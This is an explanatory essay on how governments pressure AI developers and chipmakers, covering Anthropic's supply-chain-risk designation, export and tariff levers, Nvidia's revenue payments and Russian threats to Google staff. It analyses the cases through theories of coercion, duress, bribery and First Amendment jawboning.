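# AI Companies Under State Pressure: Telling Coerced Compliance from Corrupt Exchange

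## How governments press AI companies and what companies concede

Governments regulate AI companies, buy from them, license their exports and police the cities where their staff live. An official can use any of these roles to ask for something that no law requires the company to give. Sometimes the company refuses. When it gives in, some observers tend to say that it obeyed under threat, others that it traded the concession for a favour, and others that it now shares the blame for whatever the state does next. The companies under pressure are mostly developers, which train the models behind products such as Claude (made by Anthropic) and ChatGPT (made by OpenAI). Governments also press the firms that developers depend on, above all the chip designer Nvidia.

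### The levers officials hold

Governments press AI companies mostly with tools that also have ordinary uses, which is much of what makes the pressure hard to judge. The mildest is procurement, or government purchasing. No company has a right to a contract it has not won, so a new contract is a discretionary benefit, which officials are free to give or withhold. The incentive can still be strong. *From oversight to coercion*, by the philosopher Michael Gregory, points out that a single US Defense Department AI contract can be worth billions of dollars and bring access to data that no private firm would otherwise see. Gregory compares two rival developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though both would do better if neither did. If one developer keeps its safeguards and the other drops them, the second gets the contract and the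 advantage that comes with it. Neither can count on the other to hold out, so both drop their safeguards. In Gregory's view, the government maintains this trap through the incentives it offers. The argument works only if each firm values the contract above the safeguards, and at least one firm has refused to act that way.

That firm was Anthropic, and its refusal led to a harsher measure, blacklisting, which stops others from buying too. In March 2026, after Anthropic would not lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which let the department keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work as well as its own. The courts have split over the label. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported a 2–1 appeal ruling for the Pentagon in September.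 ABC News (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, reported that a California judge's August ruling against the government was still in effect.

Export controls give officials a say over what leaves the country. If the law lists the conditions for an export licence and a company meets them, the company is entitled to the licence. Otherwise, it may be asking for a favour. For several years the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, out of concern that they would strengthen Chinese AI and the Chinese military. Officials have now used the same power on models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence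 think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers because it was difficult to separate foreign nationals from the rest.

Merger and antitrust review lets officials decide whether one company may buy another. Manus, a maker of AI agents founded in Beijing, had moved its office to Singapore by July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company, reportedly for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's top economic planning body blocked the purchase and told the parties to unwind it. By then Manus employees had already joined Meta and the startup's investors had been paid, according to Gordon (2026) in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful, but by August Manus was an independent company again, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*. Beijing's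 reason was that the startup still relied on Chinese talent and technology. The United States has similar restrictions. Its rules largely bar American investment in Chinese AI, and its officials have routinely blocked Chinese acquisitions.

Much of the power of tariffs lies in the exemptions, which officials can offer or withdraw. In January 2026 the United States began charging a 25% duty on a narrow band of advanced chips but exempted imports for use in US data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, as a result, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of the year almost untouched by the duty, and that the exemption is now in question. Lutnick has promised a broader chip tariff that would exempt companies committing to manufacture in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor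 Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

Prosecution is harder to classify from outside. In May 2026 the Paris public prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into Elon Musk's platform X and asked judges to place Musk, X and his AI company xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The suspected offences include abuse of algorithms, complicity in the distribution of child pornography and the creation of sexual deepfakes by xAI's chatbot Grok. Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. But any state would want to investigate such offences, so outsiders cannot tell from the prosecution alone whether the motive is law enforcement or leverage.

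Finally, governments can threaten a company's employees. In September 2021 Google removed an opposition voting app associated with the jailed politician Alexei Navalny in Russia after officials threatened to imprison its local staff, a person close to the company told Fortune (2021). AppleInsider's *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that agents came to the homes of Apple and Google executives in Moscow and gave them 24 hours to remove the app or face prison. Google moved its executive to a hotel under an assumed name. The Russian authorities' legal argument was that the companies were meddling in an election by offering content that Russian courts had banned.

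Exit bans are a softer form of the same pressure. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that China's planning body summoned two Manus co-founders to Beijing in March, questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The order to unwind the deal came a month later, so the founders were under both kinds of pressure at once.

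### What companies give

Companies make four kinds of concession. A developer may weaken its safeguards, usually by lifting a usage restriction, which is a rule, written into the contract or built into the model, that limits what customers may do with the model. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers while keeping its two bans, according to the appeals court's opinion as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Then in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which would override such restrictions.

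Special access means access for officials that other customers do not get, such as unreleased models, models with fewer safeguards, or user data. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a "voluntary" preview of certain new models, which only the US government receives, before any other partner. A classified threshold determines which models it covers. RUSI's commentary accepts that state access is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate, and compares the order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets regulators demand access, but on a published legal basis. Its stronger doubt is about the word "voluntary", since a company that officials have just blacklisted has little leverage to decline a polite request from the same government. Pressure over one issue can therefore secure compliance on another.

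The most familiar concession is money, and Nvidia is the plainest example. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in December 2026 that President Trump had first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds from sales of its H200 chips to China. Huang suggested 15 percent and accepted 25 (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Nvidia and its rival AMD had earlier agreed to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from weaker chips, and the administration then reversed a ban on selling them. Paying did not secure steady sales. Betz (2026) reported in November that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips after selling $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter (*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

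Those payments go to the government, while others go to causes or people close to the leader. *Trump's Corrupt Transactions* (2025), a list compiled by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, pairs gifts such as donations to the president's inaugural fund and ballroom project with official actions that followed or accompanied them. One entry lists Meta's settlement of a lawsuit brought by Trump and its donation to the inaugural fund, and gives "access and policy influence" as what Meta received. The group presents these pairs as trades, but the list cannot establish that, because companies that want something from a president have reason to give even without a deal.

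Changed model output is the hardest concession to observe, because a developer can alter what a model answers without telling anyone. The clearest public example shows only the government's demand. The "Preventing Woke AI" executive order of July 2025 uses federal purchasing to influence how models respond on contested subjects. Gregory, a critic of the order, argues that it left companies legally free to build what they liked but made it politically harder to keep certain protections. A defender could answer that a government, like any customer, may refuse to buy a chatbot it considers slanted.

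### Bribery, extortion, duress and complicity

Bribery is giving or taking something of value in exchange for an official act, with corrupt intent. Corrupt intent means aiming to get an official to misuse their position. Both the payer and the official can be guilty of bribery.

Extortion is obtaining something from a person, with that person's consent, by a wrongful threat or by misuse of office. The definition includes consent because the victim does agree to hand the thing over, and the wrong is in how the extortionist got that agreement.

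Duress is a defence for someone who did wrong because of a serious threat and had no reasonable way out. A person who pleads duress admits the act but denies deserving punishment for it. Complicity is responsibility for knowingly helping someone else do wrong, so it requires a main wrongdoer, who in these cases is usually the state.

Several of these terms can apply to the same episode. For instance, a company accused of complicity might plead duress, and courts have long disagreed over whether the same payment can be both extortion by the official and bribery by the payer.

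Whether a case is called bribery, extortion or complicity affects who can be held responsible and what remedy fits. Suppose a company pays $10 million and an official then signs a permit. If the payment was a bribe, prosecutors can charge the company's executives as well as the official, and the natural complainant is the competitor who lost out by following the rules. The remedy is to punish both sides and review the permit. If the official extorted the payment, the company is the victim and its executives are witnesses. The company may have grounds to sue, and it needs a court to stop the official or order its money returned. Complicity involves harm to a third party. A dissident whose messages reached the police through a company's servers has a complaint against the police first, and then has to ask whether the company is also answerable, however harshly the police treated it.

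People's judgments of blame do not always match the legal categories. After Apple and Google gave way in Russia, Navalny's aide Leonid Volkov wrote that they "have caved into the Kremlin's blackmail". He was accusing Russian officials of a crime against the companies while also reproaching the companies for giving in. People also describe Nvidia's payment differently. Huang told lawmakers that the chance to compete in China "was a big gift for us", while Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the testimony showed national security "up for sale". Whether Nvidia received a gift, made a purchase or paid to have a restriction lifted depends partly on what it was entitled to before the bargaining began.

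### The four requests

Real cases come with disputed facts and political loyalties attached, so it helps to have some invented ones. Imagine an AI developer with offices at home and abroad that receives these four requests:

1. An official will hold up a licence whose legal conditions the developer already meets, unless the developer gives $10 million to a project that the country's leader favours.
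2. An official will prefer the developer to a rival for a new contract if the developer gives the same $10 million to the same project.
3. A ministry will bar its contractors from buying from the developer unless the developer drops its ban on the use of its models for mass surveillance.
4. Police abroad will arrest the developer's local staff tonight unless the developer hands over a dissident's conversations with its chatbot.

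The following sections apply each legal or moral test to all four requests. Requests 1 and 2 involve the same sum and project but differ in what the official controls. The developer is already legally entitled to the licence but not to the contract. Neither request specifies whether the leader would gain personally from the project (a private benefit) or the government would gain as an institution (an official benefit), and the results of some tests depend on this.

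Request 3 involves no payment, and the threat is purely commercial. It resembles the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but the ministry could belong to any government, and it might sincerely believe that it cannot rely on a supplier with its own rules about surveillance. Request 4 is close to what Google faced in Moscow, but Google took down an app, which voters could in principle replace with a list of names passed from hand to hand. The developer would be giving the police one person's private words, and could not take them back.

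## Coercion and duress: threats, offers and the lack of a reasonable alternative

A company that gives in to an official will usually want to claim it had no choice. Philosophers have tested such claims mainly by asking what makes a proposal a threat rather than an offer. Courts ask the narrower question of whether a threat was serious enough to release someone from a contract or spare them a criminal conviction.

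### Threats and offers

Most of the modern discussion starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another when it wants to stop the other from doing something and announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it. The target must also find the announcement credible and hold back, partly to make the consequence less likely.

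These conditions rule out some cases. If the target refuses to comply, Nozick counts the threat as only attempted coercion. So the Pentagon did not coerce Anthropic into lifting its two bans, because Anthropic never lifted them. Russian officials did coerce Google, which removed the Navalny app. Coercion also requires that the threat influence the decision, so it excludes a company that had already decided to drop a safeguard and did so the day after an official's threat. Outsiders can seldom check this last condition, because it concerns the company's motives.

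Threats and offers are hard to tell apart because they have the same form, with one outcome if the target agrees and another if the target refuses. Nozick separated them by comparing the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, the situation the target would otherwise be in. A robber makes a threat because a victim who keeps her wallet gets hurt, which would not normally happen. A customer who turns down a travel agent gets no holiday but had none before, so the agent is making an offer. Some proposals combine the two. If a ministry offers a developer a contract for dropping a safeguard and threatens to blacklist the developer for keeping it, philosophers call the proposal a "throffer". It counts as a threat because refusing leaves the developer worse off than before.

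Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick saw that the two sometimes differ. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal looks like an offer compared with what usually happens, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick resolved such cases by using whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

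Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses the moral baseline throughout and sets two conditions for coercion. First, the proposal must be wrongful, meaning that the proposer threatens to make the target worse off than the target ought to be, usually by violating the target's rights. Second, the target must have no acceptable alternative to giving in. An official who wrongfully threatens to cancel a company's parking permits meets the first condition but not the second. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on the demand as well as the threat. Someone threatened with a beating may have no acceptable alternative to signing a contract, but it is much harder to say the same about committing murder.

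### A contract the government never owed

Suppose a ministry has used a developer's models for five years under one-year contracts, each worth $200 million, that give neither side a right to renewal. In the sixth year, an official tells the developer that the ministry will renew only if the developer drops its ban on using the models for mass surveillance.

The proposal is a threat if we compare it with what usually happens, because the ministry has renewed the contract every year and refusing would cost the developer $200 million that it had good reason to expect. But the developer had no right to a sixth year, so the proposal is an offer if we compare it with what the ministry owes. On this second view it fails Wertheimer's first condition, even if losing the contract would ruin the developer.

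Under Nozick's rule, the state's proposal to the developer is a threat, because the developer prefers the usual arrangement. One of his examples, which appears in the article *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, is similar. A drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands one day that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Morally, the supplier should not be selling the drug at all, but Nozick used the usual arrangement as the baseline because the addict prefers it, and he suggested that the proposal was a threat.

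This rule is too broad. A supplier whose contract is about to lapse will almost always prefer renewal, so nearly any condition that a customer attaches to renewal becomes a threat. Harry Frankfurt objected to the expected baseline for a similar reason. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they were, but the merchant is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed what a course handout, *Coercion* (2026), calls the "subtraction baseline", which is the position the target would be in without whatever the proposer contributes. Without the ministry there is no contract, so on this view a refusal to renew is not a threat.

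For judging governments, the expected baseline has a worse defect. Officials who demand money often enough make the demand normal. In a country where every licence requires a payment to the minister's cousin, an applicant who is told to pay is no worse off than expected, so the demand doesn't count as a threat. The moral baseline avoids this problem, but it works only if people agree on what the government owes. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects to defining coercion by rights at all. Coercion seems wrong because it undermines freedom, but if we have to settle whose rights a proposal violates before we can call it coercive, the loss of freedom no longer explains what is wrong with it. Under his own test, a proposal is coercive if the proposer is actively keeping the target from something better. An employer who offers islanders very low wages while stopping them from building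 boats is coercing them, even though the wages are an improvement. Similarly, a ministry that scared off a developer's other customers and then attached conditions to renewing its own contract would be coercing the developer, whatever the contract allowed.

What the ministry owes the developer is also less obvious than the contract suggests. A private customer may usually drop a supplier on a whim, but officials spend public money, and in many countries they have to award contracts on grounds that serve the public. If so, the developer has no right to the contract but does have a right to a decision made on proper grounds. Suppose the official had asked for $10 million for the leader's favourite project instead of a change to the surveillance ban. By refusing, the developer would lose the fair decision the ministry owed it, so the proposal would be a threat on the moral baseline too. With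 the surveillance ban, the answer depends on whether a ministry may properly prefer a supplier that has no such ban. Many ministries would say it may, because the purpose of procurement is to choose products that do what they need.

The legal scholar Einer Elhauge offers a test that does not depend on what anyone owes. Elhauge calls a threat "contrived" if the person making it would do the threatened thing only to gain a concession. If the ministry would have left anyway, because it does not want a supplier that limits surveillance, then the official is giving a warning, and the developer is better off for hearing it. If the ministry wants the models either way and talks of leaving only to get the ban lifted, the threat is contrived. The test suits this kind of case, but it needs evidence of what officials would have done without the bargaining, and they have an incentive to say they would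 have left. It would help to know, for instance, whether the ministry had started looking for another supplier.

### Duress as a defence to crime

Criminal courts demand far more than a threat. In January 2003 Keshia Dixon bought guns at two gun shows in the United States while under indictment for a felony, and gave a false address. At trial she testified that her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she did not buy them. No federal statute defines duress, so when Dixon's appeal reached them the justices worked from the trial judge's list of its elements:

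- The defendant faced an unlawful and imminent threat that gave her good reason to fear death or serious bodily injury.
- She had not recklessly or negligently put herself where someone would probably force her into the crime.
- She had no reasonable legal alternative, meaning a chance both to refuse and to escape the harm.
- She could reasonably expect that committing the crime would avert the harm.

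Dixon argued that she had not acted freely and so could not have had the state of mind that her crimes required. Prosecutors, she said, should therefore have had to disprove duress beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Dixon v. United States* (2006). Even if the threats had overcome her will, she still knew that she was lying on the forms and breaking the law. Duress "may excuse conduct that would otherwise be punishable", but it normally leaves every element of the offence in place, including intent. Dixon therefore had to prove that she had more likely than not acted under duress.

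This matters for companies because acting under threat is different from acting without intent. An executive who hands over user data to keep a colleague out of jail intends to hand it over, so the most the executive can claim is an excuse. The justices left open the possibility of an exception for crimes whose definition already rules out an excuse, such as those that require malice.

The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, has a somewhat broader test. According to Leo Katz's encyclopedia article *Excuse*, it excuses someone who gave in to unlawful force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" in the same situation could not have resisted. The force may be aimed at the defendant or at anyone else. The commentary on the Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress* statute, which uses the same standard, explains that the law "ought not to condemn that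 which most persons would do". New York kept the firmness test but, according to the New York State Senate's *Duress*, requires the use or imminent threat of "unlawful physical force".

None of these versions excuses a crime committed to avoid losing money. In one of Katz's examples, a man who helps with a bank break-in because his partner would otherwise take some of his property has no defence. US foreign-bribery law also recognises duress only when the threat is of physical harm. Katz describes a harder case, in which a thief steals the only manuscript of a novel that a jewellery shop assistant has spent seven years writing. He will destroy it unless she leaves the shop unlocked. The law ordinarily requires people to accept the loss of property rather than commit a crime, but Katz thinks it is not obvious whether she has a defence. A founder whose life's work is a company might make a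 similar plea.

The Model Penal Code also denies the defence to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was probable. Prosecutors could use that against a company that opened an office in a country where police were known to arrest foreign firms' staff to pressure those firms.

Courts have been slightly more receptive to arguments about financial pressure in bribery cases, because bribery requires corrupt intent and not just knowledge. In *United States v. West* (2010), two contractors charged with bribing US officers at Bagram Air Base in Afghanistan wanted to argue that the officers had extorted them. The trial judge, David Coar, would not let them use that as a defence. The bribes were for new contracts, which the officers were free to award or withhold, and the contractors had no right to them. Coar left open whether economic duress might excuse someone threatened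 with losing something they felt legally entitled to. In effect, he used a moral baseline and defined what ought to happen by legal entitlement.

### Duress in contracts

Duress is easier to prove in contract law, perhaps because the victim is asking only to undo a deal. The victim must show that an improper threat left them no reasonable alternative but to agree. Financial trouble alone is not enough, since the other side must have done something wrong. Threats to commit a crime are the obvious examples of improper threats. RVCC's textbook chapter *Real Assent* also lists threats to start a criminal prosecution, to sue in bad faith and to reveal embarrassing private details.

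*Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) uses a pair of cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty to show that whether a threat undermines consent depends more on its wrongfulness than on the pressure it creates. In one, a man tells a struggling club owner that he will stop coming, which will cost the club $1,000, unless he gets into the VIP area. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that will cost the club the same amount. The owner feels the same pressure each time, but only the threat of rumours undermines the owner's consent. A threat to do something lawful can also count as duress, which is harder to explain. In *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke* (1954), a creditor got a payment agreement by threatening to bring criminal charges over an unrelated matter. Anyone may report a crime, but the court held that using prosecution to collect a debt was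 duress. The same difficulty would arise if a prosecutor offered to drop a sound case against an AI company in return for a change to its chatbot's answers.

Governments can commit contract duress too. In the Federal Circuit case *Rumsfeld v. Freedom NY* (2003), a company packed combat rations for the US military under a $17.2 million contract, its only business. Officials knew the company was in financial distress. On 3 October 1986 a contracting officer approved a $700,000 payment, but the government withheld it until the company signed away almost all its legal claims four days later. The court held that this release was invalid. Economic pressure, even the threat of heavy losses, is not duress by itself. The government must have acted illegally, broken the contract without a good-faith belief that the contract allowed it, or violated the duty of fair dealing implied in every contract.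 It could have withheld the approved payment in good faith over poor work, but not to extract a concession.

The same company also sought the profits it would have made on future ration contracts, and lost. The judges found those profits too uncertain because nothing entitled the company to the contracts. The Public Contracting Institute's *asserting duress in signing a modification* describes a similar problem. Sand Point Services signed a change to its NASA contract in 2015 and claimed duress two years later, arguing that refusing would have meant termination, disqualification from future federal work and ruin. The appeals board required proof of a wrongful act by NASA and pointed out that the contract had a termination clause. A developer that accepted an "all lawful uses" term for fear of losing government business would face the same obstacle.

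Courts also ask whether the victim had a reasonable alternative, and often count a lawsuit as one. Kiener and Patterson think this requirement goes too far, and draw on a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Coercive pressure is the loss from refusing minus the loss from complying, while coercive burden is the sum of the two. Suppose an official demands $10 million for a licence worth $12 million. The pressure is only $2 million, so a developer could reasonably refuse, and on the usual test there is no duress. But the burden is $22 million, and the official has forced the developer to choose between two bad outcomes. Kiener and Patterson conclude that judges should ask whether the person applying the pressure acted so wrongly as to lose the right to hold the other to the deal.

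That seems right for a payment between the two parties. It is less convincing when giving in harms someone else. Whether the company could reasonably have refused may not matter to an official who wants to keep the money, but it matters a great deal to a person whom the state can now watch because the company gave in.

### Can a company be under duress?

The case against excusing corporations starts from the reasons for excusing people. Katz discusses several, including that the law should not demand heroism and that someone who commits a crime to save their family is showing a devotion we usually admire. These reasons do not fit a corporation, which cannot be terrified or killed and has no family to save. Its financial losses fall on shareholders, who can lose only what they invested and often own shares in many other companies. It also makes its big decisions through boards and lawyers,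 who usually have more time to decide than a person at gunpoint. And if financial loss could excuse a company's crimes, most corporate crimes would have an excuse, since companies so often break the law to protect their profits.

The best argument on the other side is that a corporation acts only through people. US courts convict companies by attributing to them what their employees did and knew. If a court attributes an employee's act to the company but ignores the threat behind it, the company may be convicted of a crime for which no individual deserves blame. The Model Penal Code's duress defense covers threats against another person, so a manager in California could plead duress over a threat to an employee abroad, and the company could then rely on the manager's excuse.

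The company's case is easier in contract law. Kiener and Patterson argue that duress depends on the conduct of whoever applies the pressure, so the same standard can apply to people and firms. The ration company did not have to show that anyone there was frightened.

In criminal law, the argument from attribution works only when someone has threatened people, and even then courts should be more reluctant to accept that a company had no alternative than that a lone employee had none. A company, unlike a lone employee, can move staff out of reach or give the decision to someone the police cannot arrest. Google hid its threatened Moscow executive, although it still removed the app. Threats to a company's revenue should not excuse its crimes, just as threats to property do not excuse crimes by individuals.

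### Which of the four requests are threats

The table assumes that officials normally issue licences to those who qualify, and that the ministry's contractors already buy from the developer.

| Request | Against what usually happens | Against what ought to happen | Contract duress | Criminal duress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $10 million or no licence | Threat | Threat | Yes, if suing would take too long | No |
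| 2. $10 million for preference on a new contract | Offer | Offer | No | No |
| 3. Drop the surveillance ban or lose the ministry's contractors | Threat | Depends on the ministry's reasons | Only if the ministry acts wrongfully | No |
| 4. Hand over the conversations or police arrest staff | Usually a threat | Threat | Yes | Possibly |

Request 1 is a threat on either baseline, because the developer already qualifies for the licence. If officials routinely demanded such payments, the request would be an offer judged by what usually happens, but Nozick would then use the moral baseline because the developer prefers it. Whether the request is also coercion on Wertheimer's account depends on how quickly the courts could act. A developer that can get a judge to order the licence within weeks has an acceptable alternative, but it may not have one if the case would take three years and the model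 would be obsolete by then.

Request 2 is an offer as worded, since a developer that refuses is no worse off than before. It becomes a threat if the official means that a developer that does not pay cannot win the contract. Refusing would then deny the developer the chance to compete fairly, which officials arguably owe it. Even so, the developer would find it hard to plead duress because it can give up a contract it never had, and a rival that does not pay has a stronger complaint.

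The accounts disagree most about Request 3. Compared with what usually happens, the request is a threat, because the developer would lose existing customers. On Wertheimer's account, it is wrongful only if the ministry has no right to use its power over contractors in this way. In Elhauge's terms, the ministry is giving a warning if its doubts about the developer are sincere and it would bar the developer even with no prospect of changing the developer's mind. If the ministry wants to punish the developer for saying no, the threat is contrived.

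In request 4, police who arrest foreign companies' staff every month could describe their proposal as an offer to spare them this time, as the slave owner could. Few people would accept that description. This is the only request for which criminal duress is a serious possibility, because the threat is imminent and aimed at people. The elements in Dixon's case require a threat of death or serious injury, and a night in custody may not amount to that unless the police are known to torture prisoners. The Model Penal Code requires only unlawful force, and an arrest without legal grounds arguably qualifies. The developer would still have to show that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in. Such a person might well pay $10 million to keep colleagues out of jail, but it is much less clear that they would hand over the dissident, whom the police may then arrest instead.

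## When official pressure on a company is unlawful

Whether official pressure on a company was lawful depends on which powers the officials used and why, while the company's plea of duress depends on how bad its own situation was.

A government that wants a developer to change its model can issue a formal order, which cites a law and binds the company unless a court suspends it. It can also bargain hard as a customer. For example, a ministry that wants a model without usage restrictions can buy elsewhere if the developer refuses to supply one. Or an official can threaten to use an unrelated power, such as a tax audit or a merger review, to punish the company for what it has said. Courts in many countries would treat such a threat as an abuse of office, but officials seldom admit that they are punishing a company. They say that they are enforcing the law or choosing suppliers carefully, which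 is sometimes true.

### Jawboning and the First Amendment

US courts have spent decades on this problem because the First Amendment stops the government from suppressing speech. An official who cannot ban a book may instead pressure the company that distributes it. Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure jawboning. Genevieve Lakier's *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) gives an early example, in which critics accused President Kennedy of threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them from raising prices. Steel prices are not speech, so the First Amendment did not protect the companies. It usually does not protect an AI company either when an official wants its money or its users' data, though the official may be breaking other laws.

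The Supreme Court dealt with jawboning against speech in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable books. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles and told them that their cooperation would make it unnecessary to recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed paperbacks and returned its stock. The publishers sued and won. The justices reasoned that people do not lightly ignore a veiled threat of prosecution, even if they are free to do so in theory.

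In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a US gun lobby, sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's financial regulator. The insurer Lloyd's had broken state insurance law. According to the NRA, Vullo told its executives after a school shooting in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing those violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. A unanimous Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It held that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts can consider the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive, and officials remain free to criticise and persuade. The Court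 did not decide whether the NRA's allegations were true, and in 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages.

Lakier reads *Vullo* as a categorical rule that officials may never use threats or promises to get around the First Amendment's limits on their formal powers, however small the threat and whether or not it works. Before *Vullo*, some lower courts asked whether the pressure was strong enough to overwhelm the company. Lakier's reading is broader than the court's test, which depends more on context, and Lakier accepts that judges may not recognise how much the ruling changed. Still, the reading fits the facts of *Vullo* better than the older approach because, if the NRA's account is true, Vullo offered Lloyd's leniency, which a company might have been glad to accept. When a company refuses, Nozick would call the threat only attempted coercion, but for Lakier the official has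 already broken the law by making it.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard it can be to get such a case heard. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users said that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had gone too far. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The platforms had begun restricting such posts before much of the pressure started, and had their own reasons to do so. The plaintiffs could not firmly connect particular removals to particular officials' demands. Because they wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that more was likely. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that at least one user had standing.

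Standing would be a bigger obstacle for chatbot users than for people whose posts disappear, who at least know that the posts are gone. A chatbot user who gets a slanted answer cannot tell whether an official asked for the slant, the developer chose it or it arose in training. In practice, only the developer is likely to be able to sue, and a developer that has quietly given in has little reason to do so.

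### Missouri's letters about chatbot answers

A year after *Murthy*, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, whose office had helped bring that case, put pressure on AI companies himself. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because their chatbots had reportedly placed Donald Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. He called the answers misleading, demanded internal records on how the companies shaped their models' responses, and warned that they might have broken the state's consumer protection law. He also questioned whether they deserved the immunity that federal law gives platforms for other people's content.

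Bailey had legitimate power to investigate, since a company that advertises neutral answers and supplies slanted ones may be deceiving its customers, and attorneys general often start an inquiry by demanding documents. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, and Bailey objected to the chatbots' conclusion. On the *Vullo* factors, he had the power to sue, wrote in an official capacity and named the consequences. It is hard to imagine him sending the same letters if the chatbots had ranked Trump first. The case against him would be clearer if he had written to newspapers, because lawyers still dispute how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers.

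### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

As a customer, the Pentagon had reasons to object to Anthropic's terms, but it also did things no ordinary customer can do. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on a new internal platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief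 executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth's directive of 9 January 2026 then made the disputed language compulsory in all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industries it considers essential, to compel Anthropic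 to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*.

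The formal paperwork followed on 3 March and relied on two separate laws, which is why the courts could later reach opposite results.

| | Defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
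| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September 2026) |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. By then, some customers were looking for alternatives, and more than a hundred business customers had asked about the government's measures. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. On 26 March, Lin issued an injunction that suspended the measures, including Trump's ban. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers lawfully. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

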